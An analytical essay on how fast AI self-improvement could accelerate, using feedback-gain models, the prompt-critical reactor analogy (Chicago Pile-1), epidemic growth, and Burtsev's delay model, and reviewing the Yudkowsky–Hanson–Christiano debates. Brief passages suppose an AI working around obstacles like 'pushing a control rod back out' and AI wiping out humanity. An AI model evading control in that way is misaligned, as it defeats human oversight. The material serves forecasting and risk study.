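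The result changes if the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Suppose computer speed doubles with every 18 months of the engineers' own thinking time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second nine and the third four and a half. If these engineers had chips from six doublings in the future, they would progress 64 times faster, because they would fit 64 times as much thinking into each calendar year. Each year of thought would still yield the same amount of progress.

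Delays get shorter in calendar time in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines that chip technology runs into trouble in 2020 and makes no progress for ten years. If the engineers start from 2008 chips and go through eight doublings before the delay, they are running 256 times faster, so the ten years they experience take about two weeks of calendar time.

Yudkowsky did not consider any of this realistic. The engineers would need robots and sensors that sped up with them, or physical work would limit the pace of research. The scenario also makes minds faster without making them smarter, which he thought left out the more interesting part of an intelligence explosion. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was extremely stark and omitted the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. He added that several factors can each promote the next in a loop without growth accelerating.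 Yudkowsky agreed that many such loops go nowhere. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) can make itself faster by processing its own code, but repeating the process brings no further improvement.

### Can we forecast takeoff from the present trend?

Growth can be very slow even when the gain per cycle, k, is above 1. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this point in a 2022 exchange with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to argue that crossing that threshold would not be momentous, since even very weak AI systems could have a k above 1. We need to know how long a system takes to make an improvement of a given size.

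In the view Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky, early AI systems can improve only some parts of their own design, so their progress soon stalls. Then a single innovation lifts k above 1, and the AI no longer has to wait for people. Takeoff is then very fast compared with human research, and past trends would be of little use in predicting it.

Christiano expected something more gradual. Improving AI is one job among many, and he saw no reason to expect AI to master it first. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at 15% to 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he admitted he had made the range up. Within AI research, too, AI would take over some parts while people still added value in others. Progress would therefore speed up over years, with k above 1 well before takeoff. He thought we could forecast the speed of takeoff by measuring how fast AI improves while humans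 do the research and extrapolating with a growth model. In his view, this extrapolation gave a very low probability to a takeoff within weeks, but a reasonable one to the world economy doubling in one year without first having doubled over four years.

Nate Soares, replying for MIRI's side, said his expectation of sudden change did not depend on self-improvement. He argued that humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees had not, and that AI might cross a similar one before or without rewriting itself. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had at times confused such thresholds with the point where k passes 1. Another participant argued that science often advances when many things suddenly come together, and that the abilities humans evolved turned out to be enough for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics. An AI that could do one science might therefore soon be able to do them all.

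Participants also discussed the board game Go, where programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing any human in about two years, without self-improvement. One participant recalled Christiano's answer that Go was not a competitive industry, and that jumps are smaller in competitive industries. Another suggested that an AI able to combine expert knowledge from several fields could make AI software perhaps a hundred times more efficient. Christiano replied that AI would develop such improvements slightly faster than people before it developed them radically faster. That participant answered that language models can improve smoothly on average while particular abilities appear abruptly, so the first model able to combine ideas from two distant fields might produce five useful ideas at once.

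None of these replies shows that a k above 1 is enough for a fast takeoff, and I think Christiano is right that it isn't. It is harder to say whether the trend will hold. An observed growth rate reflects the loop's gain and generation time so far, so extrapolation works only if neither changes abruptly. The human example shows that a jump in ability is possible, but it comes from natural selection, not from an industry in which many companies look for every small improvement they can sell.

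Christiano's method also needs an adjustment when AI takes over the research. If the AI systems do as much work as ten times the previous staff, and λ is 1, the first doubling after the handover takes about a tenth as long as the trend implies. r then determines how later doublings compare with that one, as in the table above.

### What a smooth equation leaves out

All the equations in this section assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an example in which the effect of this assumption can be measured. In the model, the growth rate of AI's intelligence is proportional to the intelligence of whoever engineers it. While the engineer is human, that intelligence is constant, so AI's intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months. Once AI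 matches human intelligence, it becomes its own engineer, and its intelligence becomes infinite 2.16 years later.

Now suppose that the AI engineer gets faster only when each doubling is complete. The doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, which adds up to three years. The starting speed is the same as before, and each doubling of the AI still doubles its speed as an engineer, so the ten-month difference comes entirely from letting unfinished improvements help straight away.

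We can also include the delay in the equation, as Ord suggests. Suppose AI improves at a yearly rate equal to the capability it had at the start of the delay. With no delay, its capability doubles every 8.3 months. With a delay of one month it doubles every 9 months, and with a delay of one year every 14.7 months. The smooth equation is a good approximation as long as the delay is much shorter than the doubling time.

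An accelerating model doesn't stay in that range. In the example with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the thirteenth doubling takes three months. If better software reaches the AI researchers only after a three-month training run, the equation then includes help from systems that are still in training. This happens about seven years into the nine-year forecast, so most of the forecast might still hold. But if the first doubling takes a month, every doubling is shorter than the training run, and the nine-month forecast includes help that isn't yet available from the start.

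## What does "prompt critical" mean in a reactor, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

A feedback loop can have several paths with different delays. In a nuclear reactor, most of the chain reaction completes a cycle in less than a thousandth of a second, and a small part takes several seconds. Operators can control the reactor because the chain reaction can't grow without the slow part. A reactor becomes "prompt critical" when the fast part alone can sustain the chain reaction.

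### Prompt and delayed neutrons

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. Some escape from the reactor, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The *neutron multiplication factor*, or k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. It is the reactor's gain per cycle. For a reaction to sustain itself, each fission must lead, on average, to at least one more, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*. About 41% of the neutrons must therefore split another nucleus. A reactor is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when it is 1, and supercritical when it is above 1.

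More than 99% of the neutrons are *prompt*, meaning they emerge within about a ten-trillionth of a second of the fission. The others, about 0.65% for uranium-235, are *delayed*. They come from unstable fragments of the split nucleus, which last 12.5 seconds on average before they decay.

A prompt neutron still needs time to slow down and reach another nucleus. In a worked example, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) puts the whole prompt cycle at 0.00005 seconds and the delayed cycle at 12.5 seconds. Weighting each by its share of the neutrons gives:

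average generation time = 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

Fewer than one in 150 neutrons are delayed, but the delayed ones make the average cycle about 1,600 times longer.

Suppose k is 1.001, so that each generation is 0.1% larger than the last. If every neutron were prompt, the power would double every 0.035 seconds and grow almost 500 million times in one second. With delayed neutrons included, the average generation time is 0.0813 seconds, so the power doubles about every 56 seconds and grows by only 1.2% in the first second. That gives an operator time to push in a control rod, which absorbs neutrons and lowers k.

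### The point where prompt neutrons are enough

The average is a good guide only while the reaction depends on delayed neutrons. The gain from prompt neutrons alone is 0.9935 × k. If k is 1.001, this gain is 0.9945, so a chain of prompt neutrons dies out, and the power can rise only as delayed neutrons start new chains. The reactor becomes *prompt critical* when the prompt gain reaches 1, at a k of about 1.0065.

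The table uses the DOE's figures and assumes the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 12.5 seconds. The last column shows the prediction from the average generation time.

| Total gain (k) | Gain from prompt neutrons alone | Doubling time | Doubling time predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.9945 | 48 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 1.003 | 0.9965 | 10 seconds | 19 seconds |
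| 1.006 | 0.9995 | 0.8 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.007 | 1.0005 | 0.07 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1.010 | 1.0034 | 0.01 seconds | 6 seconds |

Between the second row and the last, k rises by only 0.7%, but the power grows a thousand times faster. The neutrons move no faster, and the average generation time is 0.0813 seconds in every row. The power grows faster because the reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons to keep growing. The growth rate rises steeply but continuously with k, and at exactly the prompt critical point the power doubles about every fifth of a second.

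Further above that point, delayed neutrons hardly matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example with a k of 1.012 and a prompt cycle of 0.00006 seconds. If we ignore delayed neutrons, power grows by a factor of 7.4 in a hundredth of a second. After one second, the formula gives a factor of about 10^87. No real reactor could reach that, because the heat would destroy it or end the reaction first.

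The same IAEA example gives the excess over 1 in "dollars", where one dollar is the share of neutrons that are delayed. A reactor with an excess of one dollar is prompt critical. The unit is convenient because the safe margin depends on the fuel. Only about 0.21% of the neutrons from plutonium-239 are delayed, so a plutonium reactor becomes prompt critical at a much smaller excess than a uranium reactor.

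Prompt criticality requires both a short generation time and a gain (k) of at least 1 on the fast path. Every reactor of this kind always meets the first condition, even when its power is steady or falling. Power reactors are safe to run because they don't meet the second. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) explains that they keep k below 1 for prompt neutrons and use delayed neutrons to bring the total above 1.

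Reactors sometimes become prompt critical by accident. In 1961, someone pulled the central control rod of SL-1, a small US Army reactor, too far out by hand. Its power began doubling about every three thousandths of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three people present. But prompt criticality doesn't always destroy a reactor. According to the IAEA, operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical to produce short pulses. The fuel is designed so that heating it lowers k, which ends the pulse.

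### Chicago Pile-1

Takeoff writers most often use the example of the first human-made reactor, Chicago Pile-1. Enrico Fermi's team built it from layers of graphite and uranium in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, and used rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to hold k down. On 2 December 1942, Fermi had the last rod pulled out in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted, correctly, that the count would keep climbing.

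In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky gives the pile's k as 1.0006 and says the neutron level doubled every two minutes. These figures fit together well, since the DOE's average generation time would give a doubling about every minute and a half at that k. Taking 0.6% of the neutrons as delayed, he calculates a prompt gain of 0.9946. He says that if the prompt gain had been 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. That figure is less certain, because it implies a prompt cycle of about 0.00009 seconds, whereas Craig uses a thousandth of a second for neutrons in a reactor of this general type. Craig's value would give a doubling time of just over a second, which is still too short for anyone to have put the rod back by hand.

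The US government's account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, confirms the value of k and attributes the slow growth to the delayed neutrons. With a rod only one centimetre beyond the critical position, the intensity of the reaction took about four hours to double. This was slow enough for an automatic, motor-driven control rod to keep the pile steady.

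Fermi's team also knew about the delayed neutrons before the pile ran. The Smyth Report quotes measurements of them from May 1942, about seven months earlier. As the pile grew, the team measured its activity and extrapolated to find the layer at which it would become critical.

Yudkowsky had told the story five years earlier in a blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), to make a different point, that a process can change its behaviour suddenly even when it repeats the same step. The 57th layer of the pile was much like the 56th, but adding it had a very different result, because a k of 1.0006 leads to a very different outcome from a k of 0.9994. That difference takes time to appear. The Smyth Report notes that the neutron level took a long time to settle just below the critical point and rose slowly just above it. The two cases would therefore have been hard to tell apart at first.

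The 2013 paper applies the term "prompt critical" to AI, unlike the 2008 post. In the paper, Yudkowsky explains the term only as quick reinvestment, but the scenario in which he uses it also assumes a prompt k significantly greater than 1.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a 2025 online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the pile for a third purpose, which has little to do with the speed of takeoff. It argues that Fermi avoided a disaster, despite having few of the usual safety measures, because he understood the reaction in advance. He stopped at 1.0006, when a further 0.65% would have made the pile prompt critical. The supplement reports that the radioactivity rose about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes, as expected from 14 doublings. The Nuclear Museum says instead that Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes, although it may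 be counting from his announcement that the pile was critical. The discrepancy affects the total rise but not its rate.

### Fast and slow paths in AI

In the comparison with AI, an improvement takes the place of a neutron. The fast path consists of changes that AI systems can use soon after making them, such as a better agent scaffold (or harness) or more fine-tuning. The slow path includes pretraining (the long initial training of a new model) and, above all, the design and manufacture of chips. AI would be prompt critical if the fast path had a gain above 1 without new pretraining runs or new hardware.

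Below that threshold, a single neutron can still start a long chain. In Chicago Pile-1, which had a prompt gain of 0.9946, the chain would include about 185 prompt neutrons, counting the first, before dying out. Delayed neutrons then start new chains. The equivalent in AI would be a burst of improvement after each new model, as its developers and the model itself find better ways to use it. The burst would fade until the next model arrived. So a fast loop can produce a lot of progress even if it can't sustain a takeoff by itself.

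The margin between critical and prompt critical is probably not as narrow in AI as in a reactor. The reactor's margin is only 0.65% because so few neutrons are delayed, and nobody has shown that slow improvements make up such a small share of the gain in AI. If they made up half of it, the total gain would have to reach 2 before fast improvements could sustain themselves. AI progress could then be well above the ordinary critical point and still be limited by the time it takes to pretrain models and make chips.

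The paths are also less independent in AI. In a reactor, delayed and prompt neutrons split nuclei in the same way, and the prompt gain depends on the fuel and its arrangement. But a better scaffold is not interchangeable with a better chip. A single number for the fast path would also miss changes in its gain over time. Fine-tuning, for example, might have a high gain just after a new model appears and a low one a few months later, once developers have found the easy improvements.

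### Objections to the comparison

The analogy concerns the change in a single pile when it becomes critical. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly. In 1940, no one had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. People sometimes remember only this jump and the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, warns against inferring that AI will arrive suddenly too.

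Grace argues that the suddenness of a nuclear chain reaction explains very little of the jump in explosive power. Older explosives also used chain reactions, though chemical ones. The jump came from switching to a far larger source of energy, with nothing in between, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Critical mass may have ruled out small, feeble nuclear bombs, but progress would have been very fast even without that limit. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. If bombs had grown steadily more powerful over that period, each year would still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

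This seems right, and it removes one bad argument for a sudden takeoff. However, Grace says that once a pile reaches critical mass, the reaction proceeds much faster than the human actions that assembled it. That describes a pile past the prompt critical point. In Chicago, the reaction was slow enough for Fermi's team to follow it on a chart recorder and stop it when they chose.

Another objection is that a pile has two variables, while the simplest models of self-improvement have one. In a pile, the number of neutrons grows at a rate set by k, which depends on the amount and arrangement of the uranium. More neutrons don't raise k, so at a fixed k the growth is exponential. In the simple AI models, intelligence grows and also determines its next round of growth. Fire might be a better comparison, since it produces heat and also needs enough heat to keep burning.

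The objection is correct about the shape of growth. An AI's gain can rise or fall as it improves, as it does in the Jones equation when λ and β differ, so we can't learn from a pile whether AI progress would be super-exponential. But the objection is weaker against models with more parts. In Eth and Davidson's software-only case, the stock of hardware affects how fast software improves but doesn't grow itself, a little like the uranium. The difference between fast and slow paths also doesn't depend on the number of variables. A fire has both kinds of path if it spreads quickly through dry grass and slowly through damp logs.

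Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact in 2008, because a nuclear pile repeats the same step, whereas an AI can't apply the same software improvement twice to the same line of code. It has to find a new one each time, so its growth won't be as smooth or predictable. At best, we might consider the average multiplication factor of many improvements. In 2013 he added that an AI might look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out. He also denied that he was arguing by analogy, and said he was starting with a simple process on the way to a more complicated one.

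A deeper objection from some readers of the 2008 post was that Yudkowsky had no model of AI comparable to the precise one Fermi used to predict what would happen at layer 57. One reader thought the story established nothing that Hanson, Yudkowsky's debate opponent, would have disputed. Another thought it made a change of regime plausible without putting numbers on it. Yudkowsky largely accepts the objection in the 2013 paper, where he says we probably can't expect Fermi-style predictions about AI. The 2025 supplement treats the missing model as the main danger.

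Despite these objections, the reactor is still a useful example of a loop whose speed we can't predict from its total gain or its average cycle time. A steady trend can also mislead. Someone who knew only that Chicago Pile-1's power doubled every two minutes could not have told that a 0.65% increase in k would make it double in about a second or less. Extrapolating from AI progress that still depends on new pretraining runs and chips would be a similar mistake. A better test would be to hold the base model and hardware fixed and let AI systems improve everything else. If each round of improvement is smaller than the last, the fast path's gain is below 1 under those conditions.

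## Can a short cycle by itself cause a fast takeoff?

A short cycle can't sustain a takeoff by itself if the gain per cycle is below 1. However, a loop with a gain below 1 can still produce a large burst of progress before it dies out, and a short cycle makes that burst arrive sooner. Shortening the cycle might also change the gain.

### A gain below 1

In the comments on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Newman describes a self-improvement loop that levels off. Ten million copies of a model with an IQ of 180 design a successor with an IQ of 190. Ten million copies of that successor design a model with an IQ of 195, and the series converges on 200. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the gain is 0.5.

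Newman doesn't specify how long each design takes. The IQ reaches 199.4 after five designs, which would take five years at one design a year or five days at one a day. The ceiling doesn't depend on cycle time, so no cycle is short enough to produce a model with an IQ of 201.

Newman uses the numbers as an illustration and doesn't claim that real AI systems will follow such a series. He argues that AI could repeatedly help to improve AI without causing a runaway. He also thinks a loop that stopped somewhat above human level would still have profound effects.

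The total improvement from a loop that dies out is:

total improvement = first improvement ÷ (1 − k)

The cycle time doesn't appear in this formula, but the total can be large if k is close to 1. Suppose the first cycle doubles AI efficiency, and each later cycle produces 0.9 times as many doublings as the one before. The total is then ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement. The first nine doublings take 22 cycles, which is about five months if a cycle takes a week and 22 years if it takes a year.

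Most people would call the five-month version a fast takeoff, even though its gain never reaches 1. So a short cycle can make a takeoff fast even when the loop eventually fizzles, if the first improvement is large and later ones shrink slowly. With a gain of 0.5, the same first doubling would lead to only a fourfold improvement in total. One person who replied to Newman similarly argued that a ceiling on self-improvement hardly matters if it would be reached in 2200 and AI wipes out humanity in 2045.

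### A gain above 1

The growth rate, ln(k) ÷ T, is positive if k is above 1 and negative if k is below 1. A shorter cycle time T can't change its sign. If k is below 1, halving T only makes each burst of improvement die out twice as fast.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure of gain that doesn't depend on cycle length. Its "core feedback loop" is how much the next generation of models improves when the current generation's capabilities rise by one unit.

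When the gain k is only slightly above 1, a small increase in it can speed up growth as much as a large cut in cycle time. Raising k from 1.01 to 1.1 makes growth almost ten times faster. Cutting the cycle from a year to between five and six weeks would have the same effect.

Epidemics illustrate the difference between gain and speed. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, study how to infer the number of people each case infects from an epidemic's growth rate. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the median growth rate across 45 large American cities was 0.20 per day, which means cases doubled about every three and a half days. A later study of Japanese households found an average of 2.85 days between one infection and the next. Together, these figures imply that each case infected at most 1.77 other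 people on average.

Wallinga and Lipsitch also consider hepatitis C, which has a generation interval of around 20 years. Two common formulas give reproductive numbers of 2.9 and 6.8 for its epidemic, both higher than influenza's. But hepatitis C cases doubled only about every seven years, so influenza spread roughly 750 times faster despite its lower reproductive number.

The two estimates for hepatitis C differ because the formulas make different assumptions about how much the intervals vary, but both formulas have the same threshold, a reproductive number of 1. If each case infects exactly one other person, the number of new cases stays constant whether an infection takes three days or twenty years to pass on. Lengthening the interval would slow an epidemic, but ending it would require a reproductive number below 1.

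### A fast loop and a slow loop together

AI development has several loops that run at the same time. Newman points out that developers can run an improved model immediately on all their existing chips, whereas an improved chip design affects only the chips that factories make afterwards.

Suppose a fast loop takes one week, a slow loop takes 52 weeks, and their gains add up to 1.1. We'll call the gains g₁ and g₂. This week's improvement consists of g₁ times last week's improvement plus g₂ times the improvement made a year ago. If improvement grows at a steady rate s per week, last week's was smaller by a factor of e^(−s), and last year's was smaller by a factor of e^(−52s). Dividing everything by this week's improvement gives:

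1 = g₁ × e^(−s) + g₂ × e^(−52s)

This is a two-loop version of the Lotka–Euler equation, which demographers use for births and Wallinga and Lipsitch apply to infections. The table lists the doubling time, ln(2) ÷ s, in weeks for different ways of dividing the same total gain. The last two columns show the effect of shortening one loop without changing the other.

| Gain of fast loop | Gain of slow loop | Doubling time (weeks) | If the fast loop takes a day | If the slow loop takes 26 weeks |
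|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 378 | 378 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 201 | 198 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 60.5 | 53.3 | 34.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 26.6 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |

When one loop has all the gain, capability doubles in 7.3 years if the cycle takes a year and in 7.3 weeks if it takes a week. When the fast loop has a gain of 0.9 and the slow loop has a gain of 0.2, capability doubles in about 60 weeks, which is much closer to the slow loop's length than to the fast loop's.

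In that case, shortening the fast loop hardly helps. Cutting it from a week to a day reduces the doubling time by seven weeks, and even an instantaneous fast loop would leave a doubling time of 52 weeks. Each improvement from the slow loop sets off a chain of fast ones, which brings the total to ten times the original improvement (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). This turns the slow loop's gain of 0.2 into an effective gain of 2 per year. Halving the slow loop's length helps more, reducing the doubling time to 34 weeks.

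But when the fast loop has a gain of 1.05, shortening it speeds up growth more than shortening the slow loop does. Cutting the fast loop's cycle to a day reduces the doubling time from 13 weeks to two, while halving the slow loop's cycle saves less than two weeks. Growth no longer depends on the slow loop, as in a prompt critical reactor.

Growth does not jump suddenly when the fast loop's gain passes 1. Suppose the fast loop is almost instantaneous and has a gain of 0.99, while the slow loop has a gain of 0.11. Each slow improvement then starts a chain of fast ones, and the whole chain adds up to 100 times the original improvement. This gives the slow loop an effective gain of 11 per year and a doubling time of 15 weeks, which is fast even though each chain eventually dies out. Growth still depends on the slow loop, so if chip production stopped, for example, growth would stop soon afterwards.

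These figures are based on constant gains and interchangeable improvements, which real loops are unlikely to have. Even so, the calculation shows why we need to know a loop's gain before we can say how much its short cycle matters.

### Dividing one cycle into several

Shorter cycles don't speed up growth if each cycle achieves proportionally less. Suppose a company doubles the ability of its AI every year with one big release, then switches to monthly releases, each about 5.9% better than the last. The release cycle is twelve times shorter, but twelve monthly improvements still multiply to one doubling per year.

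A shorter cycle speeds up growth only if the gain per cycle doesn't fall too much. If the gain from a yearly cycle is 1.1, for example, the gain from a monthly cycle has to be more than about 1.008 for growth to be faster. If the monthly gain were still 1.1, growth would be twelve times faster. If it fell below 1, the loop would die out instead of growing.

Release dates are a poor guide to whether the cycle has become shorter. If the company's engineers were already using unfinished versions of the model in their research, releasing those versions to the public doesn't shorten the feedback loop. But if they used to wait for the yearly release, they can now use an improvement made in January for most of the year.

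Using improvements earlier has some value through compounding, even if the research itself is no more productive. Ord compares this to a bank balance, which grows faster when the bank pays interest daily instead of yearly. At 100% interest, a dollar becomes $2 after a year if the bank pays once, $2.61 if it pays a twelfth of the rate each month, and $2.72 if it pays continuously. At 10% interest, continuous payment raises the yearly return only to 10.5%. More frequent compounding therefore helps only modestly when growth is slow and steady, though Ord notes that it helps much more when growth is super-exponential.

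Shorter cycles can also leave a smaller share of time for research. Suppose every new model needs two weeks of testing and deployment, during which research stops. A yearly cycle then loses about 4% of its time, while a four-week cycle loses half. A two-week cycle, the shortest possible, leaves no time for research and so produces no improvement.

### Burtsev's model with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the strength of feedback, the speed of research and the delay as separate quantities. His model describes a whole research system, which can include human researchers as well as AI. The main terms are:

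- **Capability (x)** measures how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so capability rises by about 0.69 when the typical cost halves.
- **Potential gain (a)** is how strongly a rise in capability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **Operational closure (χ)** is the fraction of the potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment. A laboratory with many human reviewers can have high closure if they work efficiently, and a fully automated one has low closure if its results fail their tests.
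- **Realized gain (g)** is the potential gain times the closure, or χ × a.
- **Hardening (σ)** is how quickly further improvements become harder to find as capability rises.
- **Delay (τ)** is the time between a rise in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. It corresponds to the generation time T.

The rate of progress at any moment is the baseline rate of research, multiplied by how easy further improvements are to find and by how much the AI that existed a time τ earlier helps.

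To find out whether improvements build on themselves, Burtsev considers a system that is already progressing at speed v and gives its capability a small boost, ξ. The boost has two effects. Further progress becomes harder at once, because researchers have used up some of the available improvements. After the delay, better AI makes research more productive. The boost therefore changes at the rate:

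dξ/dt = −v × σ × ξ(now) + v × g × ξ(τ ago)

If the boost grows at a steady rate s, this becomes:

s + vσ = vg × e^(−sτ)

On the borderline between growth and decay, s is zero and e^(−sτ) is 1. The equation then reduces to vσ = vg, or g = σ. Burtsev calls the ratio between them the *recursive reproduction number*:

R = g ÷ σ

A boost grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The delay doesn't affect this threshold because a boost stays the same size when R is exactly 1, so it makes no difference whether researchers benefit from today's AI or last year's. The speed v doesn't affect it either, because faster research brings benefits sooner but uses up the easy improvements sooner by the same factor. A laboratory could therefore progress rapidly with R below 1, or slowly with R above 1.

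Once R is above 1, the delay affects how fast the boost grows. The equation has two simple limits:

- With very fast research, s approaches ln(R) ÷ τ. This is the same formula as for separate cycles, with R in place of k.
- With a very short delay, s approaches vσ × (R − 1). The delay no longer appears, and the speed of research sets the pace.

The table shows how long the boost takes to double when R is 1.5. In the middle column, vσ is 1 per year, so research productivity would fall by about 63% in a year if AI's help stayed the same. In the right-hand column, progress is twenty times faster.

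| Delay | Doubling time of the boost | Doubling time with research twenty times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Six months | 2.4 years | 11 months |
| One month | 1.6 years | 2.7 months |
| One day | 1.4 years | 27 days |
| None | 1.4 years | 25 days |

With the slower research, cutting the delay from a year to a month roughly halves the doubling time. Cutting it further has very little effect, because new AI is then ready almost immediately and the pace of research limits growth. With the faster research, the same cut from a year to a month makes the boost grow about eight times faster.

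The top row shows the opposite problem. When each improvement takes a year to return, making research twenty times faster shortens the doubling time by less than half. Researchers at this laboratory should try to shorten the delay, while those at the slower laboratory with a one-month delay should try to speed up the research.

### Testing the delay in Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev runs his model with several strengths of feedback. On his scale, today's capability is at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the present research paradigm at 1, though these positions are arbitrary. He set AGI to take 24 years without feedback, to match expert surveys with median dates around 2050.

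He varies only the potential gain, a, and fixes the delay at half a year, so his runs don't test whether a shorter cycle would produce a faster takeoff. We can test this by solving his equation again with no delay and everything else unchanged. The last column gives the results, and the other columns give his figures.

| Scenario | Potential gain (a) | Time to AGI | From AGI to superintelligence | The same interval with no delay |
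|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 years | 72 years | 72 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 years | 52.8 years | 52.7 years |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 12.9 years | 11.8 years | 11.4 years |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 years | 0.45 years | about 5 days |

In the "smooth scaling" scenario, R is always below 1, and removing the delay saves about a month out of 53 years. In the "rapid transition" scenario, removing it cuts the interval from more than five months to about five days. Cycle time therefore has a large effect only when feedback is strong.

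The rapid scenario is also an example of a fast takeoff with a relatively long cycle. The interval from AGI to superintelligence is 0.45 years, slightly less than the half-year delay, so the system that first counted as AGI has not yet contributed to research when superintelligence arrives. Help from earlier systems is enough, because feedback in this scenario is so strong that AI at the AGI level eventually makes research almost 650 times as productive as at the start.

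Feedback can matter even if R doesn't stay above 1. In the "weak supercriticality" scenario, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet the interval from AGI to superintelligence is about a sixth as long as it would be without feedback. Small boosts fade during that interval, but AI still makes research much faster.

We can't treat any of these intervals as a forecast. Burtsev has no direct measurements of the potential gain, the hardening or how closure changes, and he chose values to give a range of outcomes. The five-day figure also assumes that computing power, experiments and everything else can keep up. Hardening eventually brings R below 1 in every scenario because he fixes the limit of the paradigm, and a shorter delay would not change that limit.

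Burtsev does vary the delay in another set of scenarios, about competition, but he changes other things at the same time. In the first, closed laboratories share little with each other and have a delay of 0.3 years. In the second, an open research community has a delay of 0.5 years and puts in less effort, but its members benefit greatly from each other's work. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort and have a delay of one year. The interval from AGI to superintelligence is 6.1 years for the closed laboratories, 2.8 for the open community and 4.4 for the rival blocs. The scenario with the shortest delay is thus the slowest, although we can't tell from these runs how much the delay itself mattered.

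### Can a shorter cycle raise the gain?

The calculations so far vary the cycle time and hold the gain fixed, except in the cases where the gain falls. In real research, a shorter cycle might raise the gain. This possibility is the strongest argument that speed alone could start a takeoff.

A project might require ten design choices, each of which takes a week and has an 80% chance of being right. All ten will be right in about 11% of attempts. If the researchers can test only the finished product, they can't tell which choice was wrong when a test fails and have to start again, so they need about 93 weeks on average to succeed. If they can test each choice as they make it, they repeat only the ones that fail and need about 12.5 weeks on average.

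The shorter cycles increase total progress because they keep researchers from building nine weeks of work on an early mistake. The same number of researchers, working for the same time, achieve more than seven times as much. A given amount of research therefore yields more, which is what a loop with a gain just below 1 would need to sustain itself.

In Burtsev's model, this effect would appear as higher closure. His weak supercriticality scenario begins with a potential gain of 3, a hardening of 2 and a closure of 0.5, so R is 0.75. If faster tests raised closure to 0.8, R would be 1.2, and the loop would cross the threshold without any improvement in the AI. Burtsev allows for this link, noting that more computing power can increase closure as well as shorten development cycles.

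Closure can't exceed 1, so even perfect tests could at most double R from its value at the start of the scenario. If the potential gain is 0.5, as in the smooth scaling scenario, perfect closure would raise R only from 0.125 to 0.25. Faster feedback could therefore start a takeoff when the loop is already fairly close to sustaining itself, but not when most of the shortfall comes from weak AI or hard problems.

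Very fast cycles could also reduce closure. Burtsev warns that human review, experimental capacity and secure places to run code can become bottlenecks as the volume of work rises. An AI that proposes a thousand changes a day doesn't have a one-day feedback loop if people can check only ten of them. The case for faster cycles is strongest where tests are reliable and take little time or compute, such as checking whether a piece of code runs faster, and weaker where the only convincing test is to train a large model.

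A reader of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argued that AIs that think faster than people could quickly design hardware on which they would think faster still. After two such steps, they might be running 10,000 times as fast as their human competitors and do ten thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. The reader argued that this would be enough even without superintelligence, exponential growth or much improvement in algorithms.

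If AI could do ten thousand years of research in a year, we should expect a fast takeoff unless there was very little left to discover. But research may not speed up as much as thinking does. One reader asked how much of the work of making better hardware can happen inside a computer, since it also requires mining materials, building machines and running experiments. Another suggested starting with engineered organisms that could multiply quickly and carry out many small experiments in parallel, but described this as a sketch of what seems feasible, not a prediction.

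Newman doubted that the first human-level systems would have such a large speed advantage. He was writing in 2023, when GPT-4 was not drastically faster than a person, and he thought developers might have to accept slower systems to reach human-level performance.

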